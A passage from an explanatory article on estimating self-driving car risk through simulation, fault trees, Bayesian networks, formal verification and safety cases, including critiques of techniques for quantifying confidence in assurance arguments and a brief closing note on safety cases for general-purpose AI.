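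Liu and colleagues checked their simulator against human crashes instead, for which there are plenty of data. Their simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types resembled that in Ann Arbor. This is better evidence than most simulators have, but it concerns crashes between human drivers, and people may behave differently around a robotaxi. Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware the true position of every vehicle and pedestrian instead of simulated camera images. The plasterboard accident could never happen in such a simulation, because the software would be given the fitters' positions. To include such accidents, developers need either realistic sensor data or a model of the perception software's errors.

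Generative world models could supply the sensor data. These neural networks learn from recordings to generate what a car's cameras would see next, including the results of the car's own actions. Researchers are still working out how to judge them. *WorldLens* (2025), a set of tests for driving world models, warns of models that look realistic but behave unrealistically when developers use them for planning. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of how far such models are from being true simulators, lists another benchmark, which found that visual quality is not the same as task success. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) is about when a world model is admissible as a test.

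To estimate an accident rate, a simulation must produce rare events in the right proportions as well as make them look realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds that existing simulations of dangerous traffic distort both how people behave and how often different situations arise. Its own simulator, CrashSim, retrieves real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. This should make the crashes more realistic, but the available records are mostly of crashes between human drivers. Importance sampling also requires the probability of each simulated run in real traffic, which a realistic video of a crash doesn't provide.

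## Calculating the risk of a system from its components

Simulation is one way to estimate the rate of crashes that are too rare to observe. Another is the clear-box approach, in which engineers calculate the rate from component failures that are common enough to measure. For a self-driving car, the hard parts are finding out how often a learned component fails and how often several components fail together.

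### A fault tree for one pedestrian

A car might have two perception channels, one using cameras and the other lidar. A planner chooses the path and reacts to a pedestrian if either channel reports one. A separate monitor can stop the car when a collision is imminent. The car hits a pedestrian only if the monitor fails to stop it after either both channels miss the person or the planner makes a dangerous choice.

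Engineers draw this reasoning as a fault tree, which starts from the accident and branches down to the component failures through AND and OR gates. Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), a presentation by a safety company, gives the usual formulas for independent failures:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

Suppose each channel misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the planner makes a dangerous choice in one encounter in a million, the monitor fails one time in 100, and all these failures are independent. Both channels then miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. When the planner and the monitor are included, the car hits a pedestrian at about that same rate.

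Now suppose that 2 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that makes the other channel miss too, which engineers call common-cause failure. Both channels then miss the same pedestrian about twice in a million encounters, 200 times as often as before. The collision rate only triples, because the monitor still prevents 99 percent of the collisions. But if the monitor uses the same lidar, it may well fail when both channels do. The last row of the table assumes that it fails in half of those cases.

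| Assumption | Both channels miss, per million encounters | Collisions per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 percent of misses have a shared cause | 2.0 | 0.03 |
| The monitor also fails in half of the joint misses | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If the example fleet has a million such encounters a year and every collision causes a serious injury, it has one serious-injury crash per century in the first row and one per year in the last. The rate in the last row equals the fleet's entire claimed limit, even though each channel is as reliable there as in the first row.

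It is hard to verify that the second channel shares only 2 percent of the first channel's misses. To be 95 percent confident that the share is no higher, engineers would need to see about 150 misses by the first channel, none of them shared. At one miss per 10,000 encounters, that takes 1.5 million encounters, as many as testing the two channels together as a black box. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) mentions several standard models of common-cause failure and notes the same difficulty in estimating their parameters from so few failures.

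Components developed separately don't necessarily fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to the same specification, then ran all the programs on a million test inputs. Most of the programs failed on very few inputs or none, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if they failed independently. The experiment tested conventional programs, so we can't use it to estimate what share of misses a camera and a lidar have in common. But it does show that engineers need evidence that two components fail independently before multiplying their failure probabilities.

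### Putting the shared cause into the calculation

One reason channels fail together is that some situations are hard for all of them. Engineers can include such situations in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. Each item has a probability for every combination of its direct causes.

Say that pedestrians are mostly hidden in one encounter in 5,000. Each channel misses a tenth of the hidden pedestrians and 8 in 100,000 of the others, which is still one in 10,000 overall. Among hidden pedestrians, and among visible ones, the two channels fail independently. Then

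chance that both miss = (1/5,000) × 0.1² + (4,999/5,000) × 0.00008² ≈ 2 in a million

This is the same result as with the 2 percent share, but the engineers can now measure the inputs. A track test with 1,000 hidden pedestrians would produce about 100 misses per channel and about ten joint misses, enough for a rough check on whether the channels are independent when the pedestrian is hidden. The engineers can only run this test if someone has already identified hidden pedestrians as a condition to test.

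Werling and colleagues give other examples of shared causes. Radar and lidar software can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. Rain reduces the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also increases the car's stopping distance. On a slippery road, a car that has lost steering control may also be unable to brake in time, so stopping is a poor fallback in that situation.

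### The failure probability of a learned component

Every component in these diagrams needs a failure probability. Edge Case Research considers a single number adequate for hardware but not for software or learned components. It proposes a histogram of the intervals between failures, from which a computer repeatedly draws values to calculate the accident rate. The histogram shows how much a component's reliability varies, but if the computer draws values for the camera and lidar separately, it will often pair a short interval for one with a long interval for the other, even though fog may shorten both at once.

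Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, calculate a failure probability for a network that classifies images. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and add up

chance of an error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₘeₘ

Here p is the chance that the next input falls in a given cell, and e is the chance that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The sum has the same form as the one over driving scenarios, but each cell contains only nearly identical inputs.

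Inputs with different correct labels usually differ by at least some minimum distance. If the cells are smaller than that, every input in a cell has the same correct label. Dong and colleagues estimate this distance from labelled data and choose the cell size accordingly. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the recorded inputs into a continuous distribution. They then generate random inputs inside each cell and count how many the network misclassifies.

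In the main demonstration, the network has to give each point in a square with sides of length 1 one of two labels. The closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the demonstration used 250 × 250 cells, each 0.004 wide. The calculated chance of an error was 0.49 percent, and the upper limit at 97.5 percent confidence was barely higher, but the network misclassified 1.8 percent of ordinary test points.

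Those two figures should agree, because the method assumes that the data represent actual use, and in that case the error rate on test points estimates the same quantity. The cell method gave the lower figure for all three artificial datasets. For the one with sparse data, it gave 0.83 percent, compared with 8 percent from the test. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the network copes well with small disturbances. A more worrying explanation is that they label a cell without data by a majority vote of the network's own answers. If the network is wrong everywhere in such a cell, its estimated error rate there is zero. They concede that the vote's correctness is a strong assumption if a network performs very badly in some region.

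Photographs create a much bigger problem. An image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours contains 196,608 numbers. Even if engineers divided the range of each number in half, the number of cells would have more than 59,000 digits. They can test only a tiny sample of these cells, and they have far too few images to estimate how often images fall in each cell.

Dong and colleagues studied a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and docks by itself. They began with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts use guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little" to find dangerous deviations in a system. In one such deviation, the object detector passes a wrong label to the path planner, and the vehicle then comes too close to a pipe or hits it. They turned this chain of events into one branch of a fault tree, with the misclassification at the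 bottom.

To estimate the probability of a misclassification, they trained a second neural network to compress each camera image into eight numbers and rebuild an approximate image from them. They estimated how common the compressed images were, then added small random disturbances to a sample of rebuilt images and tested the detector on the results. The estimate stabilised as the sample grew. It also improved when they trained the detector on images altered to mislead it. But on a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can make a robot less reliable overall.

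The underwater study shows how engineers can connect a detector's errors to an accident, but it covers only how the detector labels objects. Dong and colleagues leave object position, detection timing and movement tracking to future work. They would base the vehicle's safety target on the record of human divers and remote operators, and they urge the industry to collect the missing data. The compression also leaves unfamiliar sights untested, because the rebuilt images stay close to ones the cameras have already recorded.

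### A braking system measured in two parts

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, show how much driving engineers can save by splitting a problem. Their invented car drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road and has to brake for stationary objects. Its collision rate is

collisions per km = objects per km × chance of missing an object

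If a car encounters fewer than one object per 100 km of road and fails to detect fewer than one in 1,000 of them, it will have fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. Engineers can count the objects from road records and measure the detection failures separately. If they have 95 percent confidence in each of these two limits, they have at least 90 percent confidence in the collision limit.

The sensors take several images as the car approaches an object, and a single correct distance estimate is enough to trigger the brakes. Software that fails to recognise an object in one image will probably fail again a tenth of a second later, when the object looks almost the same. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume that the images may all fail together. With ten images and a one in 1,000 chance of error in each, they put the chance of missing the object at one in 1,000, whereas independent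 errors would make it one in 10³⁰. When they want to prove that a car is unsafe, they assume independence instead. This is a sound way to treat errors that are correlated in time, but the gap between the two answers is so large that the method will not be able to prove many cars either safe or unsafe.

They also calculate how much data it would take to show that the car meets a stricter limit of one collision per million km. They set limits of one object per 1,000 km and one miss per 1,000 objects, and assume that the true rates are half of these. About 16,000 images and 26,500 km of road would then give each measurement an 80 percent chance of success, and success in both would give 90 percent confidence. Testing the whole car would take 2.3 million km without a collision to reach the same confidence.

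Most of the saving depends on where the images come from. On a road with one object per 2,000 km, a car would have to drive 32 million km to encounter 16,000 different objects. Engineers would have to stage nearly all of them on a test track or in a laboratory, and show that the staged objects are as hard to detect as real ones. The example also assumes that needless braking is harmless, which Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic because a following car may hit the braking car from behind.

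### BMW's traffic-jam system

Werling, of BMW, and three co-authors from outside the company describe the framework BMW used to develop and release its Personal Pilot L3. This system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. Their numbers are illustrative and are not those of the real car.

In the main example, the car ahead of the automated car steers around a vehicle stopped partly in the lane. This happens once in 50 hours of driving. If the automated car doesn't react, it always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. A limit of one fatal crash per billion hours allows the automated car to fail to react in only one of every 2 million such encounters. Showing this by testing the complete car would take about 2 million successful trials.

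The example car therefore has three separate channels, using camera, lidar and radar, and brakes when at least two of them detect the obstacle. In 1,000 trials, the three sensors miss the obstacle zero, one and two times respectively. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 trials may still miss the next obstacle, so Werling and colleagues add one to each count of misses and two to the number of trials. The estimated miss rates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the same obstacle about 1.1 times in 100,000 trials. Testing the three together as a black box would take about 100,000 successful trials to reach the same estimate.

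The result is still 22 times the permitted rate. The calculated rate would meet the limit if each sensor completed about 2,450 trials without a miss, far fewer than 2 million. But if one in 800 of a sensor's misses then had a shared cause, those misses alone would reach the limit. Training the three channels on separate data, as the example design requires, should reduce shared causes, but 2,450 trials can't show that it has reduced them enough.

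A fault tree whose only outcomes are "detected" and "missed" also leaves out late detection, which can be just as dangerous. Werling and colleagues use fault trees for early estimates, then move to a Bayesian network that includes the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle. To find out what affects that distance, they recommend track tests that vary several conditions together. In their artificial data, the angle of the stopped vehicle had an effect only at higher speeds. Testing all 16 combinations of four conditions in 96 runs revealed this effect, while changing the conditions one at a time in 100 runs did not.

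A program then draws 100,000 random encounters from the network. Each has a speed, a position for the stopped vehicle and three detection distances. The car can react once two of the three sensors have detected the stopped vehicle. The program calculates the speed of any collision from the remaining distance, and the chance of an injury from that speed and the masses of the vehicles.

The simulation gives 5.6 crashes with a severe or fatal injury per 100,000 encounters, or 1.1 per million hours. Human drivers in the example have 0.15 per million hours in all situations combined, so this one scenario produces more than seven times the total allowed. Complete misses by two independent sensors account for at most a fifth of these crashes. The main problem is speed, because at higher speeds the sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs longer to stop. The engineers in the example therefore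 limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

The model seems more useful for finding that remedy than for calculating the total. The simulation's error band of about 20 percent covers only the randomness of the 100,000 draws. The total leaves out dangerous scenarios that nobody has listed. It also leaves out software bugs, which BMW tries to prevent by following the development rules of ISO 26262.

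### Causes that have no number

An analyst who leaves a cause out of a fault tree in effect gives it a probability of zero. Edge Case Research lists this as an open problem with its own method, since the tree may be missing unknown triggering conditions. Causes are easiest to miss when no component breaks. In the shopping street, separate models of each program could be accurate and still leave out the accident, because it resulted from how the prediction software handled the fitters' wrong label.

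Nancy Leveson later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents of this kind. Analysts draw a diagram of which parts of a system, including people, control which others. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for reasons why each dangerous case might happen. In the shopping street, it is dangerous to omit the command to brake, and one possible reason for omitting it is that the planner treats everything labelled "van" as immovable.

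Neither STPA nor HAZOP provides a probability for any of these causes. Engineers can try to measure how often people step out from behind objects next to parked vans. They can also change the design without measuring this, for example by making the car slow down beside any open van. The design change may well prevent more injuries than a better estimate would, but the assessor still doesn't know how much risk remains.

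End-to-end driving systems have far fewer components to analyze. In the purest form, a single neural network turns camera images into steering and speed. It has no separate pedestrian detector to test and no label that analysts could trace through a fault tree. They can still treat the whole network as one component and measure how often it gives a dangerous command, but for rare failures they must then rely on black-box testing again.

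An independent monitor would make part of the calculation possible again. In BMW's example, the software that normally drives the car isn't safety-critical, because the three simple braking channels take over if it doesn't react sufficiently. A developer could back up an end-to-end network in the same way. The collision rate would then depend on how often the network gives a dangerous command and how often the monitor fails to correct it. If the network and the monitor use the same cameras, multiplying those two numbers would be as risky as it was for the two perception channels.

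### What proofs and state models can add

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a model of a system always has a stated property. This works well for a simple monitor. Werling and colleagues use a rule for the distance at which a car has to react to a stationary obstacle:

safe distance = v²/(2a) + vT + margin

Here v is the car's speed, a is its deceleration and T is its reaction time. At 60 km/h, with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a reaction time of half a second, the distance is 28 metres plus the margin. Engineers can prove that a car that follows the rule will stop in time, and that the monitor's program applies the rule correctly.

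The proof holds only if the sensors report the obstacle and the brakes perform as assumed. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 5 metres per second squared, a car without a margin hits the obstacle at 32 km/h. Other road users can break the assumptions too. Popov describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules by the company Mobileye that should eliminate crashes if everybody in traffic follows them. A proof can therefore remove programming errors from the monitor's one in 100 chance of failure, but engineers still have to measure the risk from other causes.

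A program can sometimes prove that a neural network gives the same answer everywhere in a small region around one image, but the calculation becomes impractical for large networks and images. The proved region is also normally smaller than one of Dong and colleagues' cells. If it covers 70 percent of a cell, a cautious analyst has to assume that the network is wrong everywhere in the other 30 percent. The resulting upper limit on the error rate is valid, but far too high to support a claim that failures are rare.

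In probabilistic model checking, engineers describe a system as a set of states with probabilities or rates for moving between them, and a program calculates the chance of reaching a bad state within a given time. Popov and colleagues from Intel Labs used this method for motorway driving. In their model, the car is either driving normally or facing a hazard that it has detected, detected late or overlooked, and an accident can follow. They took the frequency and duration of hazards from drone recordings of German motorways, and varied the numbers they couldn't measure.

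With the model's parameters, the chance of an accident over 9,100 hours, or about 900,000 km at 100 km/h, stays below 4 percent if a promptly detected hazard can never cause one. But the car meets about 160 hazards an hour, so the chance over the same period rises to nearly 80 percent if each promptly detected hazard has a one in a million chance of ending in an accident, to represent a failure of the safety monitor.

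They also found that it hardly mattered how long the car overlooked a hazard, between roughly one and three seconds. This result seems to come from the model's parameters, which set the chance of an accident for each overlooked hazard, not for each second of overlooking it. That chance is only a few in 100,000. A car at 100 km/h covers more than 80 metres in three seconds, so the finding is not good evidence that slow perception is safe.

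The calculation also assumes that the time spent in each state follows an exponential distribution, mainly because this makes the model easy to solve. This assumption is a smaller concern because Popov cites a 1975 result by Bev Littlewood which implies that, when accidents are very rare, the overall accident rate depends on the share of time spent in each state and the accident rate in that state, and hardly at all on the exact distribution of those times.

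Engineers can also use such a model in reverse to set a component's requirement. At Popov's hazard frequency, a car that is allowed one accident per 10 million miles needs a monitor that fails in fewer than one in 26 million hazards. Confirming this on the road with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million miles without a failure, the same distance as the crash-free test of the whole car. Engineers can shorten the test only by staging or simulating the hazards, or by proving part of the monitor correct.

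## Judging how much confidence a safety argument deserves

Road tests, crash comparisons, simulations and fault trees each cover part of the risk, and each depends on different assumptions. An assessor can't average their results, because evidence such as thirty million crash-free miles and a proof that the monitor's program is correct has no common unit. Developers combine such evidence into an argument called a safety case, and the assessor has to decide how much to trust that argument as a whole.

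### A safety case for the example fleet

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of safety-case templates for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. They build each one from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is a fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence or a set of smaller claims supports the claim. "The fleet is safe" is too vague for any evidence to support directly, so the writer first has to replace it with something precise. A short version for the example fleet might look like this:

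- Claim: over the next year, the fleet will have fewer than one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles.
  - Subclaim: the operator's records include every serious-injury crash.
    - Evidence: a comparison with police and hospital records.
  - Subclaim: inside its design domain, the present software stays below the limit.
    - Evidence: 30 million miles without a serious-injury crash.
    - Evidence: simulated scenarios, weighted by how often they occur.
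  - Subclaim: the car reacts safely when it leaves its domain, for example in the first snow.
    - Evidence: tests on a slippery track.
  - Subclaim: next year's driving will resemble the driving in the tests.
    - Evidence: the planned share of night driving and a log of software changes.

The top-level argument is that these four subclaims together establish the claim. This argument needs its own justification, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. In practice, the doubt is often about this justification, because it is easier to check four subclaims than to show that no fifth is needed.

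A defeater is a specific reason why a step in the argument might be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a hospital record of a broken hip that the operator never counted. An undercutting defeater only removes support for a claim. For example, if the 30 million miles turn out to have been driven mostly by day, the fleet may still be below its limit, but the record no longer supports that claim.

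### What standards and regulators require

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, sets out eight stages, from defining the operating context to verifying the finished system. Version 1.1, of July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage. Each stage produces part of the safety case, whose top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument for this claim is split into safety inside and outside the defined operating context. At many points, the developer must also argue separately that an input, such as the list of hazardous scenarios, can be trusted.

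SACE leaves out some of the hardest parts. Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe". They also cover only work done before deployment, although the top claim extends to the system's whole life, so a developer who followed all eight stages would still need other evidence that the system remains safe after deployment.

The American standard UL 4600 also requires a safety case and does not set a crash-rate limit. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) cites the standard's rule that an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on objective data. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification rather than a full ISO standard, was published in December 2024 and covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls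 for an argument that the AI components meet their safety requirements, supported by evidence about training data as well as tests. None of these documents sets a minimum numerical confidence for the argument as a whole.

The UN regulation of June 2026 requires manufacturers to present a safety case for vehicle approval. The approval authority assesses it along with test results and the manufacturer's safety management. The regulation could not yet be in force in early December 2026, because under the treaty behind such regulations, a new one takes effect no sooner than six months after the UN notifies the member countries.

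Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives ministers the power to authorise self-driving vehicles but leaves it to later regulations to set the requirements for applicants. The Law Commissions, whose proposals led to the Act, had recommended that each applicant submit a safety case. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

### Ten claims at 95 percent

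Writers on safety cases use "confidence" to mean an assessor's probability that a claim is true, which is different from the statistical confidence of a road test. Suppose a safety case requires ten independent claims to be true, and the assessor is 95 percent confident in each. The assessor's confidence that all ten are true is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

Suppose a safety argument needs ten claims to be true, and an assessor has 95 percent confidence in each. Without assuming that the claims are independent, the assessor can guarantee only 50 percent confidence in the whole argument. In this worst case, no two claims are ever false together, so the ten 5 percent chances of error add up. In the best case, all ten are false in exactly the same circumstances, and confidence stays at 95 percent. The assessor usually doesn't know where between these two figures the truth lies. To reach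 95 percent for the whole argument, the assessor needs about 99.5 percent confidence in each claim, whether assuming independence or the worst case.

Some of the claims may already contain a probability. Conservative Bayesian inference might, for instance, give 95 percent confidence that the example fleet meets its limit, provided that the test was representative, while the assessor is 90 percent sure that it was. Overall confidence that the fleet meets its limit is then at least 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 percent, and could be as high as 95.5 percent, depending on how likely the fleet is to meet its limit if the test was not representative. Reporting only the original 95 percent would leave out the assessor's doubt about the test.

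### Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic

A Bayesian network can represent claims that depend on one another. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a program that passes its tests. The program and the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test result is right, come from the same specification. The assessor is 99 percent sure that the specification is correct. If it is, the program has a 99 percent chance of being correct and the oracle a 95 percent chance. If it is wrong, these chances fall to 50 and 2 percent. A correct program always passes with a correct oracle and passes half the time with a faulty one. An incorrect program passes 5 percent of the time with a correct oracle and 30 percent of the time with a faulty one.

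From these inputs, a correct program passes 97 percent of the time and an incorrect one 14 percent. A correct program is therefore only about seven times as likely to pass, so passing is rather weak evidence of correctness. Bloomfield and Rushby report 33 percent instead of 14, but this can't follow from their stated inputs, because the figure is a weighted average of 5 and 30 percent and must lie between them. They say that they chose the inputs arbitrarily and that the relationships matter more than the values. The network still shows that the oracle is the weak point. If the engineers first check that the specification is easy to test, an incorrect program's chance of passing falls to 8 percent.

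Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some of the weight uncommitted. A report on the fleet might put 0.7 on the claim being true, 0.1 on its being false and 0.2 on neither. The belief in the claim is then 0.7, and its plausibility, which is one minus the weight against it, is 0.9. To combine this with a second report that has the same weights, Dempster's rule multiplies every pair of weights, discards the pairs that contradict each other and rescales the rest:

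belief = (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7) / (1 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The rise from 0.7 to 0.9 is justified only if the two reports are independent. If both analysts used the same faulty simulator, the second report adds nothing. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that discarding contradictions can also produce odd results. In a version of his example, one crash investigator assigns 99 percent to a map error and 1 percent to the brakes, while another assigns 99 percent to a sensor and 1 percent to the brakes. The rule then assigns 100 percent to the brakes, because they are the only cause both investigators considered possible.

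In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. After r observations in favour and s against, the usual formulas are

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Herd and Heinemann apply them to software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In a test, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand because the test images may not be good enough.

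The 0.956 is the share of cones the detector found, not the probability that the detector is good enough. These data would make it practically certain that the detector meets a requirement to find 90 percent of cones and practically certain that it fails a requirement to find 98 percent, yet the belief would be 0.956 in both cases. An assessor who combines such a number with opinions about other claims is mixing a success rate with a degree of confidence.

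### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA asked whether such calculations are good enough to decide if a system may enter service. They examined twelve techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017). Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one uses weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced each inventor's own example where they could, then changed it slightly and looked for an implausible result. They found one for nine of the twelve techniques. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an unsuitable example.

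In several cases, good evidence hid bad evidence. In one argument, a Dempster-Shafer technique gave a score of 0.80 to the claim that engineers had dealt with all 21 listed hazards. When Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence on one hazard from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable, the score fell only to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable. A safety engineer would have investigated that hazard before accepting the argument.

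Describing 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.08 and made the argument unacceptable, even though the system and the evidence had not changed. Analysts have much freedom in how they divide up hazards, so a developer could get an argument accepted by splitting hazards into a longer list.

In another technique, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 to 0.1 percent lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent. A third technique assessed the frequency and severity of failures separately, so it could not distinguish a system whose worst failure was extremely rare from one whose worst failure was also its most frequent, although the second was about a million times as risky. On a questionnaire, two completely incompetent engineers could earn a very high score because they worked independently,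 attended the workshops and had documented records of their competence.

Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that techniques for quantifying confidence in safety arguments work. One group had tested its own technique on 31 master's students, but used the same answers to set the technique's parameters and to check its accuracy. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its approach would make assessments more accurate, but their opinions don't show that it does.

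A counterexample proves that a technique can fail but not that it usually does, and Graydon and Holloway do not claim that the underlying theories are wrong. They think the inventors of a technique should have to show that it works. They would like to see whether different analysts reach similar results, whether acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. The last test would be the most convincing and the hardest, because accidents are rare and companies keep most safety cases confidential.

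### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this criticism but still see a use for numbers, which they calculate last in their own approach. They recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" differently, and that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on a numerical risk estimate while engineers seriously doubted the seals.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes the approach as a systematic search for defeaters, or challenges to the argument. The writer records each one with its answer and aims for deductive steps, in which the parent claim must be true if its subclaims are. The goal is an indefeasible argument, one that no credible new information would overturn. Any remaining doubts must be small, both singly and together, before anyone calculates a probability. For example, ten minor warnings from a program that checks software might be tolerable,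 but a hundred would not be.

This order deals with the example with 21 hazards, because an assessor would notice the bad evidence and reject the argument before calculating anything. An assessor would also reject an argument whose hazard list is almost certainly incomplete. But this depends on the people who look for defeaters. If they all believe that the pedestrian tests are broad enough, and none of them thinks of two fitters carrying plasterboard, they will go on to the calculation without having found the flaw.

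Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend calculating confidence by multiplying confidences or adding up doubts, as with the ten claims. They no longer recommend either method for general use, because the result is always very low for a large argument and hardly depends on the argument's content. They now choose the rule according to how the subclaims support the parent claim. The table uses their example of three subclaims held at 90, 85 and 80 percent confidence.

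| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must be true, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each step relies on the previous one | Multiply the conditional confidences (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the risk | Average | 85% |
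| Each supports the whole claim, and the doubts overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and the doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three opinions can give anything from 55 to 99.7 percent confidence depending on the rule used to combine them, so the choice of rule matters far more than whether an expert says 85 or 90 percent.

Averaging confidence across hazards looks wrong for a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it for arguments that divide the risk among separate hazards, with each hazard weighted by its share of the risk. For ten equal hazards, each controlled with 95 percent confidence, the average is 95 percent, while multiplying the confidences gives 60 percent. The average is the probability that the system will cope with one hazard picked at random. But a fleet that drives 10 million miles in a year will meet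 all ten, and if any uncontrolled hazard is enough to push the fleet over its risk limit, the safety claim is true only if the operator controls all ten.

Graydon and Holloway's objection to relabelling also applies to averages. Two subclaims with 95 and 50 percent confidence average 72.5 percent, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts at 95 percent each raises the plain average to 90.9 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived because each part of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. Their reasoning doesn't extend from test campaigns to hazards, since anyone who is 95 percent sure that a car copes with all pedestrians must be at least as sure that it copes with pedestrians at night. The better answer is to use the weights in Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula. If the ten parts share the stronger subclaim's original weight of one half, the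 average stays at 72.5 percent.

They treat the side claim as one more factor to multiply by. In their example, testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program has no unreachable code (code that no input can trigger), and an automatic analysis of the program gives 90 percent. If the doubts are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5 percent. They then multiply this by their 90 percent confidence that the two methods are diverse, and get 89.5 percent. This is lower than the 95 percent from testing alone, so the extra evidence appears to reduce confidence. Multiplying in effect assumes zero confidence if the methods are not diverse, even though the test results would still count. Allowing for that raises the figure to at least 99 percent.

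Bloomfield and Rushby use their method to compare arguments, find the steps that contribute most to the doubt, and judge whether more evidence is worth gathering. They don't present it as a way to decide on release, so the figures only need to be roughly right relative to each other.

### Updating confidence while the car drives

Herd and Heinemann try to keep the confidence figure current after release. They give the claim about the cone detector a safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether the claim still holds. In a simulated drive, a program checks camera frames in groups of ten and counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. It turns each group's results into an opinion and uses that to update the opinion about the claim.

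Herd and Heinemann want one bad frame among thousands to affect confidence immediately, although it would hardly matter in an ordinary count. They add the ten results to the earlier evidence, then move some of the belief to disbelief in proportion to the weight of the violations. In their simulation, confidence dropped when the detector missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others, and then recovered slowly. Confidence rose during long stretches without violations.

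This design is reasonable for an alarm, but the penalty stays the same size as evidence builds up, while each clean frame counts for less and less. Suppose that a single violation within ten frames moves a twelfth of the belief to disbelief, which is the most natural reading of the rule, and that such violations come at regular intervals. If earlier evidence is negligible by comparison, belief falls to about 64 percent after ten violations and 11 percent after a hundred, whether they are a thousand frames apart or a million. Even a very good detector would therefore eventually lose nearly all its belief if it stayed in service long enough.

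Herd and Heinemann say that their rule is not Bayesian and that they chose quick reactions over exact probabilities. They leave to later work how to discount old evidence, which might fix the problem, and how to handle successive groups of frames that are not independent. Camera frames taken a fraction of a second apart rarely are. Herd and Heinemann could count missed cones only because the simulator provided the position of every cone. A car on a real road would need another way to detect what it had missed.

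### General-purpose AI systems

Developers of general-purpose AI systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots and software agents, have begun to write safety cases too. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why the older practice doesn't suit these systems well. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Its behaviour depends on the prompt and on the tools that others connect to it, and the firm that supplies it may change it without telling the companies that build on it.

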